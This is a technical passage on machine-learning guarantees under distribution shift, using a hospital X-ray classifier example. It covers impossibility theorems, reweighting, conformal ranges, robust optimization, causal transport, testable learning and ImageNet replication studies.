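A cleverer learning method does not remove the need for $\lambda$, and the simplest reason is that some kinds of input may never occur in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives a short proof. Suppose a tenth of hospital C's films show infants and none of the training films do. Suppose also that there are two ways of labeling C's films, which agree on every adult and disagree on every infant. A method that learns only from the training films produces the same classifier in both cases, so under one of the labelings that classifier is wrong on at least half of the infant films, or at least 5% of all C's films.

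*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves a stronger result, in which the deployment inputs look almost exactly like the training inputs. Suppose each film is described by one number, its brightness, and the class consists of threshold rules, which label a film 1 (pneumonia) if its brightness is below some cutoff $t$ and 0 otherwise. There are $2n$ evenly spaced points on a line, alternating between deployment and training and starting with deployment. Every training point is labeled 0 and every deployment point is labeled 1.

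Two threshold rules disagree on the points between their cutoffs. Because the points alternate, any such stretch contains at most one more point of one kind than of the other. The two disagreement rates therefore differ by at most $1/n$, and the divergence is $2/n$.

To find $\lambda$, suppose there are $i$ training points and $j$ deployment points below the cutoff. The rule gets those $i$ training points wrong, and it also gets the $n-j$ deployment points above the cutoff wrong. The sum of the two error rates is

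$$\frac{i}{n} + \frac{n-j}{n} = 1 - \frac{j-i}{n}$$

Since $j-i$ is either 0 or 1, the smallest possible sum is $\lambda = 1 - 1/n$.

A rule that makes no training errors must have its cutoff at or below the first training point. It can then get at most one deployment point right, so its deployment error is at least $1-1/n$. With 100 points of each kind, half the divergence is 1%, the training error is 0% and the deployment error is at least 99%. The domain adaptation bound gives 0% + 1% + 99% = 100%, so it is almost exact here.

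The paper gives slightly different figures, with the divergence equal to $\xi$, the spacing between neighboring points, and $\lambda$ equal to $1-\xi$. In its illustration, which has six points of each kind and $\xi = 2/23$, these formulas give a divergence of 0.09 and a $\lambda$ of 0.91, but the paper's definitions give 0.33 and 0.83. The conclusion still holds, because in both versions the divergence approaches 0 and $\lambda$ approaches 1 as the number of points grows.

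Covariate shift holds throughout the example. No input occurs in both distributions, so the correct answer for a given input never changes. The paper adds that one could give each input a very small probability in the distribution it is missing from without changing the outcome, so the result doesn't depend on the lack of overlap.

So far this shows only that one kind of rule fails. To cover every method, Ben-David and colleagues compare two possible worlds. The training data and the deployment inputs are the same in both, but the deployment points all have the label 1 in the first world and the label 0 in the second. Any classifier is right about each deployment point in exactly one of the two worlds, so its two deployment error rates add up to 100%. A method receives the same information in both worlds, so its choice of classifier can't depend on which world it is in. For any method, there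 is therefore a world in which its deployment error rate is at least 50% with probability at least 1/2. Each world still has a threshold rule with no deployment errors, so the high error rate isn't due to the lack of an accurate rule.

A second construction keeps $\lambda$ small and lets the divergence grow. Suppose brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at hospitals A and B. Films below 0.97 have label 1, those between 0.97 and 0.99 have label 0, and those above 0.99 have label 1. Hospital C's films all lie above 0.99, interleaved with the training films there but sharing no brightness values with them. Again there are two possible worlds. C's films all have label 1 in the first and label 0 in the second. The rule "always 1" errs on 2% of training films and is perfect at C in the first world. The rule that assigns 1 below 0.97 and 0 above it errs on 1% of training films and is perfect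 at C in the second. The joint error is therefore at most 2% in both worlds, but no method can determine which rule to use.

An obvious remedy is to give more weight to the training films that most resemble hospital C's. Those are the films above 0.99, so the method would choose "always 1", which labels every film at C correctly in the first world and incorrectly in the second. Without reweighting, the method would choose the cutoff at 0.97, with the opposite results.

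| Assumptions | Left unrestricted | Result without deployment labels |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift and small divergence | Joint error | Every method can fail |
| Covariate shift and small joint error | Divergence | Every method can fail |
| Small divergence and small joint error | Whether correct answers change | Minimizing training error is enough |

"Every method" means any algorithm that receives labeled training examples and unlabeled deployment inputs, in any quantity, and must return a classifier. The classifier doesn't have to belong to the class $H$. The theorems don't cover methods that receive some deployment labels or that may return no classifier. They hold for threshold rules, linear classifiers and many other classes.

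The first row matters most for claims about representative data. In the alternating example, the training inputs are a smaller set that matches the deployment inputs almost perfectly, as far as any threshold rule can detect, and the correct answers never change. A buyer might check that the company's films match hospital C's and correctly believe that a radiologist would read a given film the same way anywhere. The buyer could still end up with a classifier that is wrong about 99% of hospital C's films.

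### Making the inputs look alike inside a model

A neural network converts each film into an internal representation, a list of numbers, and classifies that instead of the original film. Many adaptation methods train the network so that a discriminator given the representations can't distinguish training films from deployment films, while the classifier still does well on the labeled films. This reduces the first two terms of the bound together.

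*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can make the third term large. In the paper's example, training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 have the label 1. Deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 have the label 1. The rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no mistakes on training or deployment inputs, so $\lambda$ is 0 if the class contains this rule.

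Now let the network add 1 to every training input and subtract 1 from every deployment input. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the divergence is 0. But the training inputs labeled 1 occupy the upper half of this range, while the deployment inputs labeled 1 occupy the lower half. At each point, any rule is right for one set and wrong for the other, so $\lambda$ has risen from 0 to 1. A classifier with no training errors would be wrong about every deployment input.

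Unequal label proportions cause a milder version of this problem in practice. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.0% of the Indiana films. If the films from both places looked exactly alike inside the network, the classifier would report pneumonia equally often in both. It can't match both rates, so its two error rates must add up to at least 33.2%. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

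$$\mathrm{err}_P + \mathrm{err}_Q \ge \tfrac12\,(D_{\text{labels}} - D_{\text{representations}})^2$$

Each $D$ is a Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound applies when the first distance is at least as large as the second. For perfectly aligned X-rays it gives only 8.4%, so the count of positive films is more informative in that case.

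The experiments used three collections of handwritten or photographed digits in which the ten digits occur in different proportions. In four pairings of a training collection with a deployment collection, accuracy on the deployment digits rose quickly in fewer than 10 rounds of alignment training, then slowly declined while accuracy on the training digits kept improving. The theory would predict this decline, though the experiment doesn't isolate label proportions as the cause. Without deployment labels, a developer would see only the improving training accuracy and the shrinking difference between the two sets of inputs.

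### Replying that real shifts are not worst cases

Nobody expects pneumonia to alternate with brightness, and Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, argue that true labels are never worst-case because nobody chooses them to defeat a particular classifier. If they were worst-case, they add, we would see accuracies of exactly 0%. How benign real shifts are is an empirical question. A general belief that they are benign doesn't give a numerical error bound, so Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with a specific premise.

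They train a second model, a critic, to agree with the company's classifier $h$ on training inputs and disagree with it on deployment inputs. The critic's disagreement discrepancy is the difference between the two rates:

$$\Delta(h,h') = \mathrm{dis}_Q(h,h') - \mathrm{dis}_P(h,h')$$

If the critic's answers happened to be the correct ones, $\Delta$ would be the rise in the classifier's error rate. The premise is that the real rise is no larger than the one implied by the critic. With $n_P$ labeled training films and $n_Q$ unlabeled deployment films held back from the critic's training, the premise implies with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

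$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \le \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_P(h) + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_P + 4n_Q)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_P n_Q}}$$

where the hats mark values measured on those films. Suppose the critic disagrees with the classifier on 2% of 2,000 films from A and B and on 9% of 2,000 films from C. The critic then contributes 7 points and the sampling margin another 6.1, so at 95% confidence the classifier's error rate at C is at most 17.1%. The calculation doesn't require any labels from C.

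Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets at a stated confidence of 99%. When the critic worked from the network's output scores, the bound was at least as high as the true error for 98.9% of the shifts. The same was true in only 12% to 30% of cases for four earlier methods, which aim for an accurate estimate rather than a safe limit. The bound was also looser, differing from the true error by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 7 to 11 for the estimates.

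These results exclude networks trained to make the two sets of inputs look alike. For those networks, the bound held only 75% of the time. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this failure, because such training removes the differences the critic needs. Giving the critic the network's full internal features made the bound hold 100% of the time, but also made it much looser.

The method also depends on finding a good critic. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two labels, training with the original objective can produce a critic that is not the most damaging one, even with unlimited data. The resulting bound is tighter than it should be and may be false. The paper's corrected objective found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. With only two labels, as in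 the pneumonia example, the original and corrected objectives are equivalent. With either objective, the true error still exceeded the bound more often than promised when the promised failure rate was very low.

A larger difficulty is that, apart from sampling error, assuming the premise is equivalent to assuming the bound, as Rosenfeld and Garg point out. They also note that no bound is possible without some assumption. In the alternating example with 100 points of each kind, the best threshold critic for the classifier that labels everything 0 has a discrepancy of 1%. Before the sampling margin, the method would therefore limit the error rate to 1%, while the true rate is 100%. The method's record on past shifts is good evidence that such cases are rare among similar shifts, but it doesn't show whether hospital C is such a case. Checking would again require labels from C.

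A premise that excludes the alternating example directly has to limit how quickly the correct answer can change between similar inputs. Let $c(x)$ be the probability that the classifier is wrong about input $x$, and assume covariate shift, so that $c$ is the same function at every hospital. Suppose $c$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between films. Let $\rho$ be the average distance one would have to move the training films to turn their distribution into hospital C's. Then

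$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \le \mathrm{err}_P(h) + K\rho$$

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) builds a similar certificate. It combines $\rho$, which is either a design limit or an upper estimate from data, with a computed limit on how sharply the model's output can change. According to the paper, without an assumption about labels, the bound would need an extra term that can't be identified from unlabeled deployment data.

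In the alternating example, $\rho$ is only the spacing $\xi$ between neighboring points. But the classifier that labels everything 0 is right about each training point and wrong about the deployment point next to it, so $K$ is $1/\xi$ and $K\rho$ is 1. The company can compute how sharply its own model responds to a change in a film, but the correct diagnosis depends on disease and radiologists. To certify the classifier at hospital C, somebody would have to justify a limit on how sharply the correct diagnosis changes for films that no radiologist has labeled.

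## Assumptions and tests that restore a guarantee

Several assumptions could connect hospital C to hospitals A and B, including a limit on how sharply the correct diagnosis varies between similar films, a known change in the mix of patients, a maximum size for the shift, and a causal diagram of how the hospitals differ. Some learning methods return no classifier when the deployment inputs appear too different from the training inputs. Hospital C can also label a few hundred of its own films, and the other approaches should be judged against that option.

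### Reweighting the training data

Suppose that 200 of the company's 2,000 test films show patients over 80. The classifier errs on 20 of those and on 60 of the other 1,800, which makes 4% overall. At hospital C, half of the films show patients over 80, and nothing else is different. Importance weighting estimates the error rate at C by counting each test film according to how common such films are there:

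$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\,[\,w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\,], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of input $x$ in training and deployment. If $c(x)$ is the probability that the classifier errs on input $x$, the formula comes from multiplying and dividing by $p(x)$:

$$\sum_x q(x)\,c(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,c(x)$$

Covariate shift allows the same $c(x)$ on both sides. In the example, each film of a patient over 80 gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each other film gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The 80 mistakes then count as 133, so the estimated error rate at C is 6.7%.

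Unequal weights make a sample less informative. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which gives 720 for these 2,000 films. If we hold the number of films in each age group fixed, Hoeffding's inequality gives the weighted estimate the same margin as 720 ordinary films, 4.6 points, and the upper limit for C is 11.2%. If only 20 of the test films showed patients over 80, their weight would be 50, the effective sample size would fall to 79, and the margin would grow to 13.8 points. With no such films at all, the weight would be infinite and there would be no estimate.

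The guarantee therefore has three premises. Every kind of film that occurs at C must also occur in training, the weights must be right, and covariate shift must hold. Unlabeled films from C provide evidence about the first two but not the third. The overlap between training and deployment must also be substantial. In the example where training and deployment points alternate, each deployment point could have a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in training. Reweighting would then be correct in theory, but 10,000 training films would almost certainly include none of the deployment points.

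The company can find weights for age by counting patients. For whole films, it can train a discriminator to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that a film came from C rather than from its own data, then weight the film in proportion to $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues tried this in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) on data with only five inputs. One of their two discriminators gave $\hat p = 1$ in about 2% of cases, which made the weight infinite, so they limited $\hat p$ to between 0.01 and 0.99. This limit keeps the calculation stable, but in a real deployment it could hide a kind of case that never occurred in training.

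### Prediction ranges under shift

Conformal prediction puts a range around each prediction. Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in the hospital. The company takes 99 patients it did not use in training, records how far off the model was for each, and sorts the 99 errors. If the 90th smallest is three days, the range for a new patient is the prediction plus or minus three days. When the new patient is exchangeable with the other 99, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so the range contains the actual stay with at least 90% probability. This guarantee holds even for a bad model, though a bad model produces wide ranges.

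Under covariate shift, the new patient is no longer exchangeable with the others. Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee by giving each of the 99 errors its importance weight before finding the 90% point. They assign the new patient's weight to an infinitely large error, because nobody knows the real one yet. If the 99 patients each have a weight of 1 and the new patient has a weight of 12, the new patient carries 12/111, or 10.8%, of the total weight. That is more than the 10% of cases the range may miss, so the range is infinite, and the hospital can see that the company has too little data on such patients.

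The researchers tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary ranges contained the truth 90.2% of the time without a shift. When the researchers resampled the test cases to favor certain inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%. Using the true weights raised it to 90.8%, and using weights from either discriminator raised it to 91.0%. The resampling guaranteed that covariate shift held, but anyone applying the method at hospital C would have to assume it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a similar correction for label-proportion shift, with weights that depend on the label instead of the input.

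Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, deal with shifts that nobody can describe exactly. The user fixes a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each past case in advance, usually giving recent cases more. If the cases are independent and the target is $1-\alpha$, then

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1-\alpha - \frac{2\sum_i w_i\, d(Z_i, Z_{\text{new}})}{1+\sum_i w_i}$$

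where $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The last term is the possible loss of coverage. It is zero if nothing has changed, so the weights cost no coverage in that case, though they usually make the ranges somewhat wider or more variable.

Suppose each case gets 99% of the weight of the one after it. If the distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 per case, the loss is at most 2 percentage points. Drift ten times as fast raises the bound to 20 points. After a sudden change, the bound falls as new cases arrive, to 37 points after 100 cases and 5 points after 300.

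Barber and colleagues applied these weights to two and a half years of data on electricity passing between two Australian states. Ordinary ranges meant to cover 90% of the amounts covered 85.2%, and weighted ones covered 89.0%. When they shuffled the data to remove the drift, the ordinary method covered 89.9%.

This success depended on a steady supply of recent cases with known answers. Hospital C has contributed none, so every labeled case is at an unknown distance from C, and the weights cannot be chosen to favor closer cases. The same paper includes an example of this kind, predicting how the Democratic vote changed in each American county between 2016 and 2020. Ordinary ranges built from counties in the Eastern time zone contained the true change in only 74.3% of the other counties.

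A tighter version of the bound compares only the distributions of the model's errors. A scanner logo on C's films would then add nothing to the loss if the model ignores it. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the bound further by replacing total variation with an often much smaller distance. But the company can't measure the model's errors at C without labels from C, so it can't calculate the loss under either version.

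### Guarantees for every nearby distribution

Distributionally robust optimization assumes a limit on the size of a shift instead of describing the shift. The developer chooses a distance and trains the model to do as well as possible on the worst distribution within that distance of the training distribution. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) found in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that this often improves performance on unknown subpopulations, but also proved that it sometimes needs more data to reach a given accuracy.

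The same idea can certify a finished model. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, measure shifts with the Hellinger distance, defined by

$$H(P,Q)^2 = \tfrac12 \sum_z \big(\sqrt{p(z)} - \sqrt{q(z)}\big)^2$$

where $z$ is a film together with its label. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let $e$ be the classifier's error rate in training conditions. If we count each mistake as 1, their theorem says that for every $Q$ within a distance $r$ of $P$ (up to a maximum $r$ that depends on $e$),

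$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \le e + 2r(1-r^2)\sqrt{2-r^2}\,\sqrt{e(1-e)} + r^2(2-r^2)(1-2e)$$

For an error rate of 4%, this gives limits of 11.3% at a distance of 0.1, 21.7% at 0.2 and 34.6% at 0.3, before any allowance for sampling error. The calculation needs only the model's losses on a sample, so it works for a network of any size. Weber and colleagues applied it to image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Unlike importance weighting, it also covers changes in the correct labels.

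The robust limit gives a much weaker guarantee. If age were the only difference at hospital C, which is doubtful, the rise from 10% to 50% of patients over 80 would be a Hellinger distance of 0.32. At that distance, the robust limit is 38%, while the reweighted estimate was 6.7%. The limit is higher because it also has to hold for every other shift of that size, including one that makes the films the classifier gets wrong more common.

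Someone also has to justify the distance. In a simpler model of shift, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of C's cases can be anything at all and the rest look like the training cases. The worst-case error rate is then $(1-\varepsilon)e + \varepsilon$, or 8.8% for $\varepsilon$ = 5%. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) studies this model for losses that have no upper limit, and notes that training data alone cannot identify the amount of shift in deployment. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), many methods rely on heuristic or even arbitrary choices. Its own procedure holds out the most extreme fifths of each group in the training data and picks the distance that works best for minority groups in the held-out data. This is a sensible way to tune a model, but the extreme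 cases at A and B may be nothing like the cases at hospital C.

Theory gives a minimum distance when the developer centers the guarantee on the sample itself, because the distance must be large enough to include the distribution that produced the sample. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) gives a formula for this minimum when distance is measured by how far cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Under that formula, halving the distance takes $2^d$ times as much data for inputs with $d$ dimensions, or about a million times as much for 20 dimensions. This minimum allows only for sampling error, not for any shift in conditions.

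Unlabeled films from C can show that a chosen distance is too small, but not that it is large enough, because the distance also includes any change in the labels.

### Causal diagrams

The age calculation relied on the assumption that hospital C differs only in its patients' ages. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of transportability, which they began publishing in 2011, gives a way to state such assumptions and derive what follows from them.

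The first step is to draw a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For the X-rays, age affects disease, age and disease affect the film, and disease affects the label. A selection diagram adds a square pointing to every variable that may be produced differently at the two hospitals. A square at age means that the hospitals may have different age mixes. Leaving out a square at the film assumes that patients of the same age and disease status have the same kinds of films at both hospitals.

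The theory mainly concerns the effects of actions. Write $P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x))$ for the probability of outcome $y$ when somebody sets $x$, for instance by giving patients a drug. If age, $z$, accounts for every difference between the places that affects the outcome, then the effect in the new place is

$$Q(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x), z)\; Q(z)$$

The first factor comes from the trial, and the second comes from the new population's age distribution. The earlier drug example used this formula. The drug prevents 1 death per 100 young patients and 10 per 100 old ones, which averages to 1.9 per 100 in a trial where 10% of patients are old.

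The right formula depends on where the squares are, and data may not be enough to place them. Suppose the new hospital records only whether patients use a walking frame. At the trial hospital, half of the old patients and none of the young ones had a frame, so 5% of all patients did. At the new hospital, 10% do. If it has twice the share of old patients, the square belongs at age, and the drug will prevent 2.8 deaths per 100 people. If it has the same age mix but gives every old patient a frame, the square belongs at the frame, and the drug will still prevent 1.9. The share of patients with frames is 10% in both cases, so choosing the right formula requires knowing how the hospital hands out frames.

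For a fixed classifier, a square at age alone gives

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) = \sum_z Q(z)\;\mathrm{err}_P(h \mid z)$$

which is the reweighting by age from before. The diagram makes the weights much easier to find, because the company needs only C's age distribution and not a comparison of whole films. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one hospital wants predictions from another but will reveal only what fraction of its patients have some sensitive characteristic. That fraction is enough if patients with the same value of the characteristic are alike at both hospitals in their other inputs, and if the outcome depends on the inputs in the same way.

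Unlabeled films can show that part of a diagram is wrong. If films of 85-year-olds at C look different from those at A and B, age cannot be the only difference between the sites. But leaving out the square at the label means assuming that radiologists at C read films the same way as those at A and B, and checking that requires labels or knowledge of the radiologists' training and instructions.

### Learners that may refuse

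The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation apply to methods that must return a classifier. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, drop that requirement. Their learner receives labeled training cases and unlabeled deployment cases, and either accepts and returns a classifier or rejects. In the simplest version, one rule in the class is right about every case in both places, so the joint error $\lambda$ is 0. The learner must then meet two conditions, each with probability at least $1-\delta$:

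- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's deployment error is at most $\varepsilon$.
- Completeness: if the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

Completeness rules out a learner that always rejects. Neither condition limits how the deployment inputs may differ from the training inputs, so the learner has to detect any difference that could matter.

One way to do so is the disagreement-region test. Suppose each film is a single number, its brightness, and the correct rule is a cutoff. The training films show that the cutoff lies somewhere between 0.48 and 0.52. All the remaining cutoffs give the same label to any film outside that interval, so the learner only has to measure what share of C's films fall inside it. If the share is 1%, any remaining cutoff errs on at most 1% of C's films and the learner can accept, but if it is 30%, the learner rejects.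 With many inputs per film, the region is the set of points where rules close to the learned one disagree.

The moment-matching test suits more complicated rules. The moments of a distribution are the averages of its inputs and of their products, up to some degree. The learner proceeds as follows:

1. It estimates the moments of the deployment inputs.
2. It rejects if any of them is far from the corresponding moment in training.
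3. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and classifies each case by the polynomial's sign.

This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial. For two straight lines in one input $x$, the average squared difference depends only on the averages of $x$ and $x^2$. If those averages match in training and deployment, lines that are close in training stay close in deployment. The proof extends this to the correct rule by requiring two polynomials, one above the rule everywhere and one below, that are close together on average in training. Matching moments keep them close in deployment, so the rule between them stays close to the fitted polynomial.

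The test quickly becomes computationally demanding, since 1,600 inputs have about 275 billion moments of degree four or less. The efficient versions also assume that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution such as a Gaussian, which X-ray pixels do not. Even with such a distribution, some classes of rules require impractically many examples. For rules in which raising an input can never change the output from 1 to 0, Klivans and colleagues prove that any such learner needs at least $2^{0.04d}$ examples when the number of inputs $d$ is large. At 1,000 inputs, that expression is about a trillion.

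A more basic limit arises when no rule is accurate on both the training and deployment data. In the alternating example, the training data leave only one deployment point in 100 in doubt, so the disagreement-region test would accept a classifier that is wrong about nearly every deployment point. The soundness condition doesn't apply there because the joint error $\lambda$ is 99%. In general, the moment-matching theorem guarantees an error of at most $32\lambda + \varepsilon$, but for the earlier X-ray example, where $\lambda$ is 10%, that bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

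Later methods have improved the factor of 32, but none can remove $\lambda$, for much the same reason as in the impossibility theorems. A complete learner has to accept whenever C's inputs have exactly the same distribution as the training inputs, even if C's labels are all reversed. With reversed labels, $\lambda$ is 100% and a classifier that fits the training labels is wrong about nearly every case in C, so a guarantee of error well below $\lambda$ would be false.

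*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to networks that predict numbers. Its learner guarantees a deployment error of at most the sum of $\lambda$, the lowest training error in the class, and $\varepsilon$. For networks with one hidden layer and smooth S-shaped units, the learner runs in polynomial time if the training inputs are bounded and meet a further technical condition. For the most general class of networks in the paper, the running time is exponential in a quantity that doubles with every extra layer, so the result doesn't yet help with a modern image classifier.

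In Stavropoulos's method, the learner accepts only if its classifier meets the condition underlying the earlier limit of $\lambda + \varepsilon$. The paper also proves that for linear rules with $d$ Gaussian inputs, a broad family of algorithms, including gradient descent, needs time that grows at least as fast as $d^{\,c/\varepsilon}$ for some constant $c$.

PQ learning, which Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, rejects individual inputs instead of the whole deployment. The learner returns a classifier and a selector that decides which inputs to classify. When $\lambda$ is 0, PQ learning guarantees that the selector rejects at most a share $\varepsilon$ of training inputs, and that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all deployment inputs are both accepted and misclassified. The error rate among accepted inputs can therefore be higher than $\varepsilon$. With a limit of 2%,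 up to 4% of the accepted films may be misclassified if the selector accepts half of C's films, and up to half if it accepts only 4% of them.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two kinds of refusal are equally hard without assumptions about the training inputs. A learner that rejects has found some difference, however faint, between training and deployment inputs. The paper's method uses such differences to keep dividing the inputs into regions until, in each region, either the learner accepts or nearly all the inputs come from just one of the two sets. It then refuses to classify inputs in the regions that consist almost entirely of deployment inputs. PQ learning was already known to be hard, so even linear rules probably have no efficient learner of either kind without assumptions about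 the training inputs. An efficient method exists if the learner may ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

When $\lambda$ isn't 0, refusing individual cases can be costly. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the best known guarantee. If the selector may reject a share $\eta$ of training inputs, the share of deployment cases that are accepted and misclassified is at most

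$$\lambda_{\text{test}} + \frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\lambda_{\text{train}} + \min_{f \in H} \mathrm{err}_P(f)\Big) + \varepsilon$$

where $\lambda_{\text{train}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ are the two parts of the joint error. In the X-ray example these were 4.5% and 5.5%, and the lowest training error was 4%. If the selector may reject 10% of training films, the limit is 90.5%. Allowing it to reject half of them brings the limit down to 22.5%.

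### Labels from the deployment site

Hospital C could instead test the classifier on a labeled random sample of its own films. To certify an error rate of at most 7% with 95% confidence, it would fix the number of films in advance and issue the certificate only if so few mistakes would have at most a 5% chance of occurring at a true error rate of 7%. The table gives three plans, using exact binomial probabilities instead of Hoeffding's looser limit.

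| Films to label | Mistakes allowed | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0 | 18% |
| 225 | 9 | 59% |
| 500 | 25 | 89% |

A radiologist would take about 17 hours to label 500 films at two minutes each. In the invented examples, none of the other routes produced a limit as low as 7%. Importance weighting gave 11.2%, but only by assuming covariate shift. The method with a critic gave 17.1%, the domain adaptation bound gave 24% with an assumed value for $\lambda$, and the robust limit was 38%. These routes save labels but can require very many unlabeled films. For linear rules whose boundary passes through the origin, one theorem in Klivans and colleagues' 2024 paper requires at least $d^4$ unlabeled deployment inputs, which is 6.6 trillion when $d$ is 1,600.

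The labeled sample works for any kind of shift that has already happened, including a disagreement between radiologists. Its guarantee holds only if the hospital drew the films at random, the labels are the ones it cares about, and later films come from the same distribution. Records can confirm the first premise, and a second reading of some films can test the second. The third fails as soon as C opens its heart clinic, so the hospital would have to keep sampling, and each new sample would certify the model only for the conditions it came from.

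A few hundred labels also can't rule out rare failures or show that the model works for small groups. Other methods are still useful when labels are slow, expensive or dangerous to obtain. For example, a hospital using a model that predicts whether patients will be alive in five years would have to wait five years for the first labels.

### Which routes use training data alone

| Route | Needed from hospital C | Main premise that unlabeled films can't confirm |
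|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting, including weighted conformal ranges | Unlabeled films | Covariate shift |
| Conformal ranges with fixed weights | Nothing | The labeled cases are close to C's |
| Robust optimization | Nothing | The shift is within the chosen distance |
| Transport formula | The mix of patients | No square is missing from the diagram |
| Testable and PQ learning | Unlabeled films | The joint error is small |
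| Labeled sample | A few hundred labels | Later films resemble the sampled ones |

Only robust optimization and conformal ranges with fixed weights can work from training data alone, and both guarantees depend on how far deployment conditions are from training conditions, which the training data do not show. The company can use its training data to calculate how much worse its classifier could get for a shift of a given size, but it needs information from or about hospital C to find out how large the shift there is.

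## What distribution-shift benchmarks have found

Worst-case limits, such as the 38% for hospital C, may be far above the error rates that real shifts cause. Researchers measure the effects of real shifts with benchmarks, which are shared datasets for training and testing many models under the same conditions. A distribution-shift benchmark measures each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution (held-out accuracy) and on data from a different distribution (shifted accuracy). If held-out accuracy reliably predicted shifted accuracy, hospital C could estimate the classifier's error rate from the company's test results.

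### Repeating the procedure that made a test set

The smallest change one can study is to collect the same kind of data a second time. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. They took candidate photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used, with about the same years and search terms. They then showed paid online workers grids of 48 photographs and asked them to pick the ones that showed a given class, such as goldfish. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. For each class, they chose ten photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test set, for a total of 10,000.

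Every model tested was 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance variation in a sample of 10,000 accounts for about one point at most. The researchers also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and found drops of 3 to 15 points.

The newest models improved slightly more on the new photographs than on the old ones. They should have improved less if the drop in accuracy came from researchers' years of tuning models on the old test set. A model's accuracy on the new photographs was about 1.11 times its accuracy on the old ones, minus 20.2 points, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still have contributed equally to every model's drop, which this comparison would not detect.

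The choice of photographs mattered much more. The researchers built two other test sets from the same Flickr candidates, with different rules for selection frequency.

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take photographs with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

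The researchers reviewed all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels. The choice of rule still changed accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the difference between the best and worst modern networks they tested.

Neyman argued that the sampling method makes a sample trustworthy, and his methods fix every unit's probability of inclusion. In ImageNet's procedure, those probabilities depend on a search engine and on the judgment of whichever workers accept the job. Nobody can list the population that either test set represents, and two runs of the procedure can easily sample different populations, so repeating it may not produce a second representative sample.

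Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the drop to the matching step. Ten workers give only a rough measurement of a photograph's true selection frequency. Suppose workers pick a clear photograph 90% of the time and an unclear one 50% of the time, and that 90% of ImageNet's photographs are clear but only 30% of the Flickr candidates are, because ImageNet's makers had already thrown out most of the unclear ones. By Bayes' rule, among photographs that exactly eight of ten workers picked, 98% of those from ImageNet are clear, compared with 65% of those from Flickr. The Flickr photographs are therefore harder on average, even though their measured score is the same.

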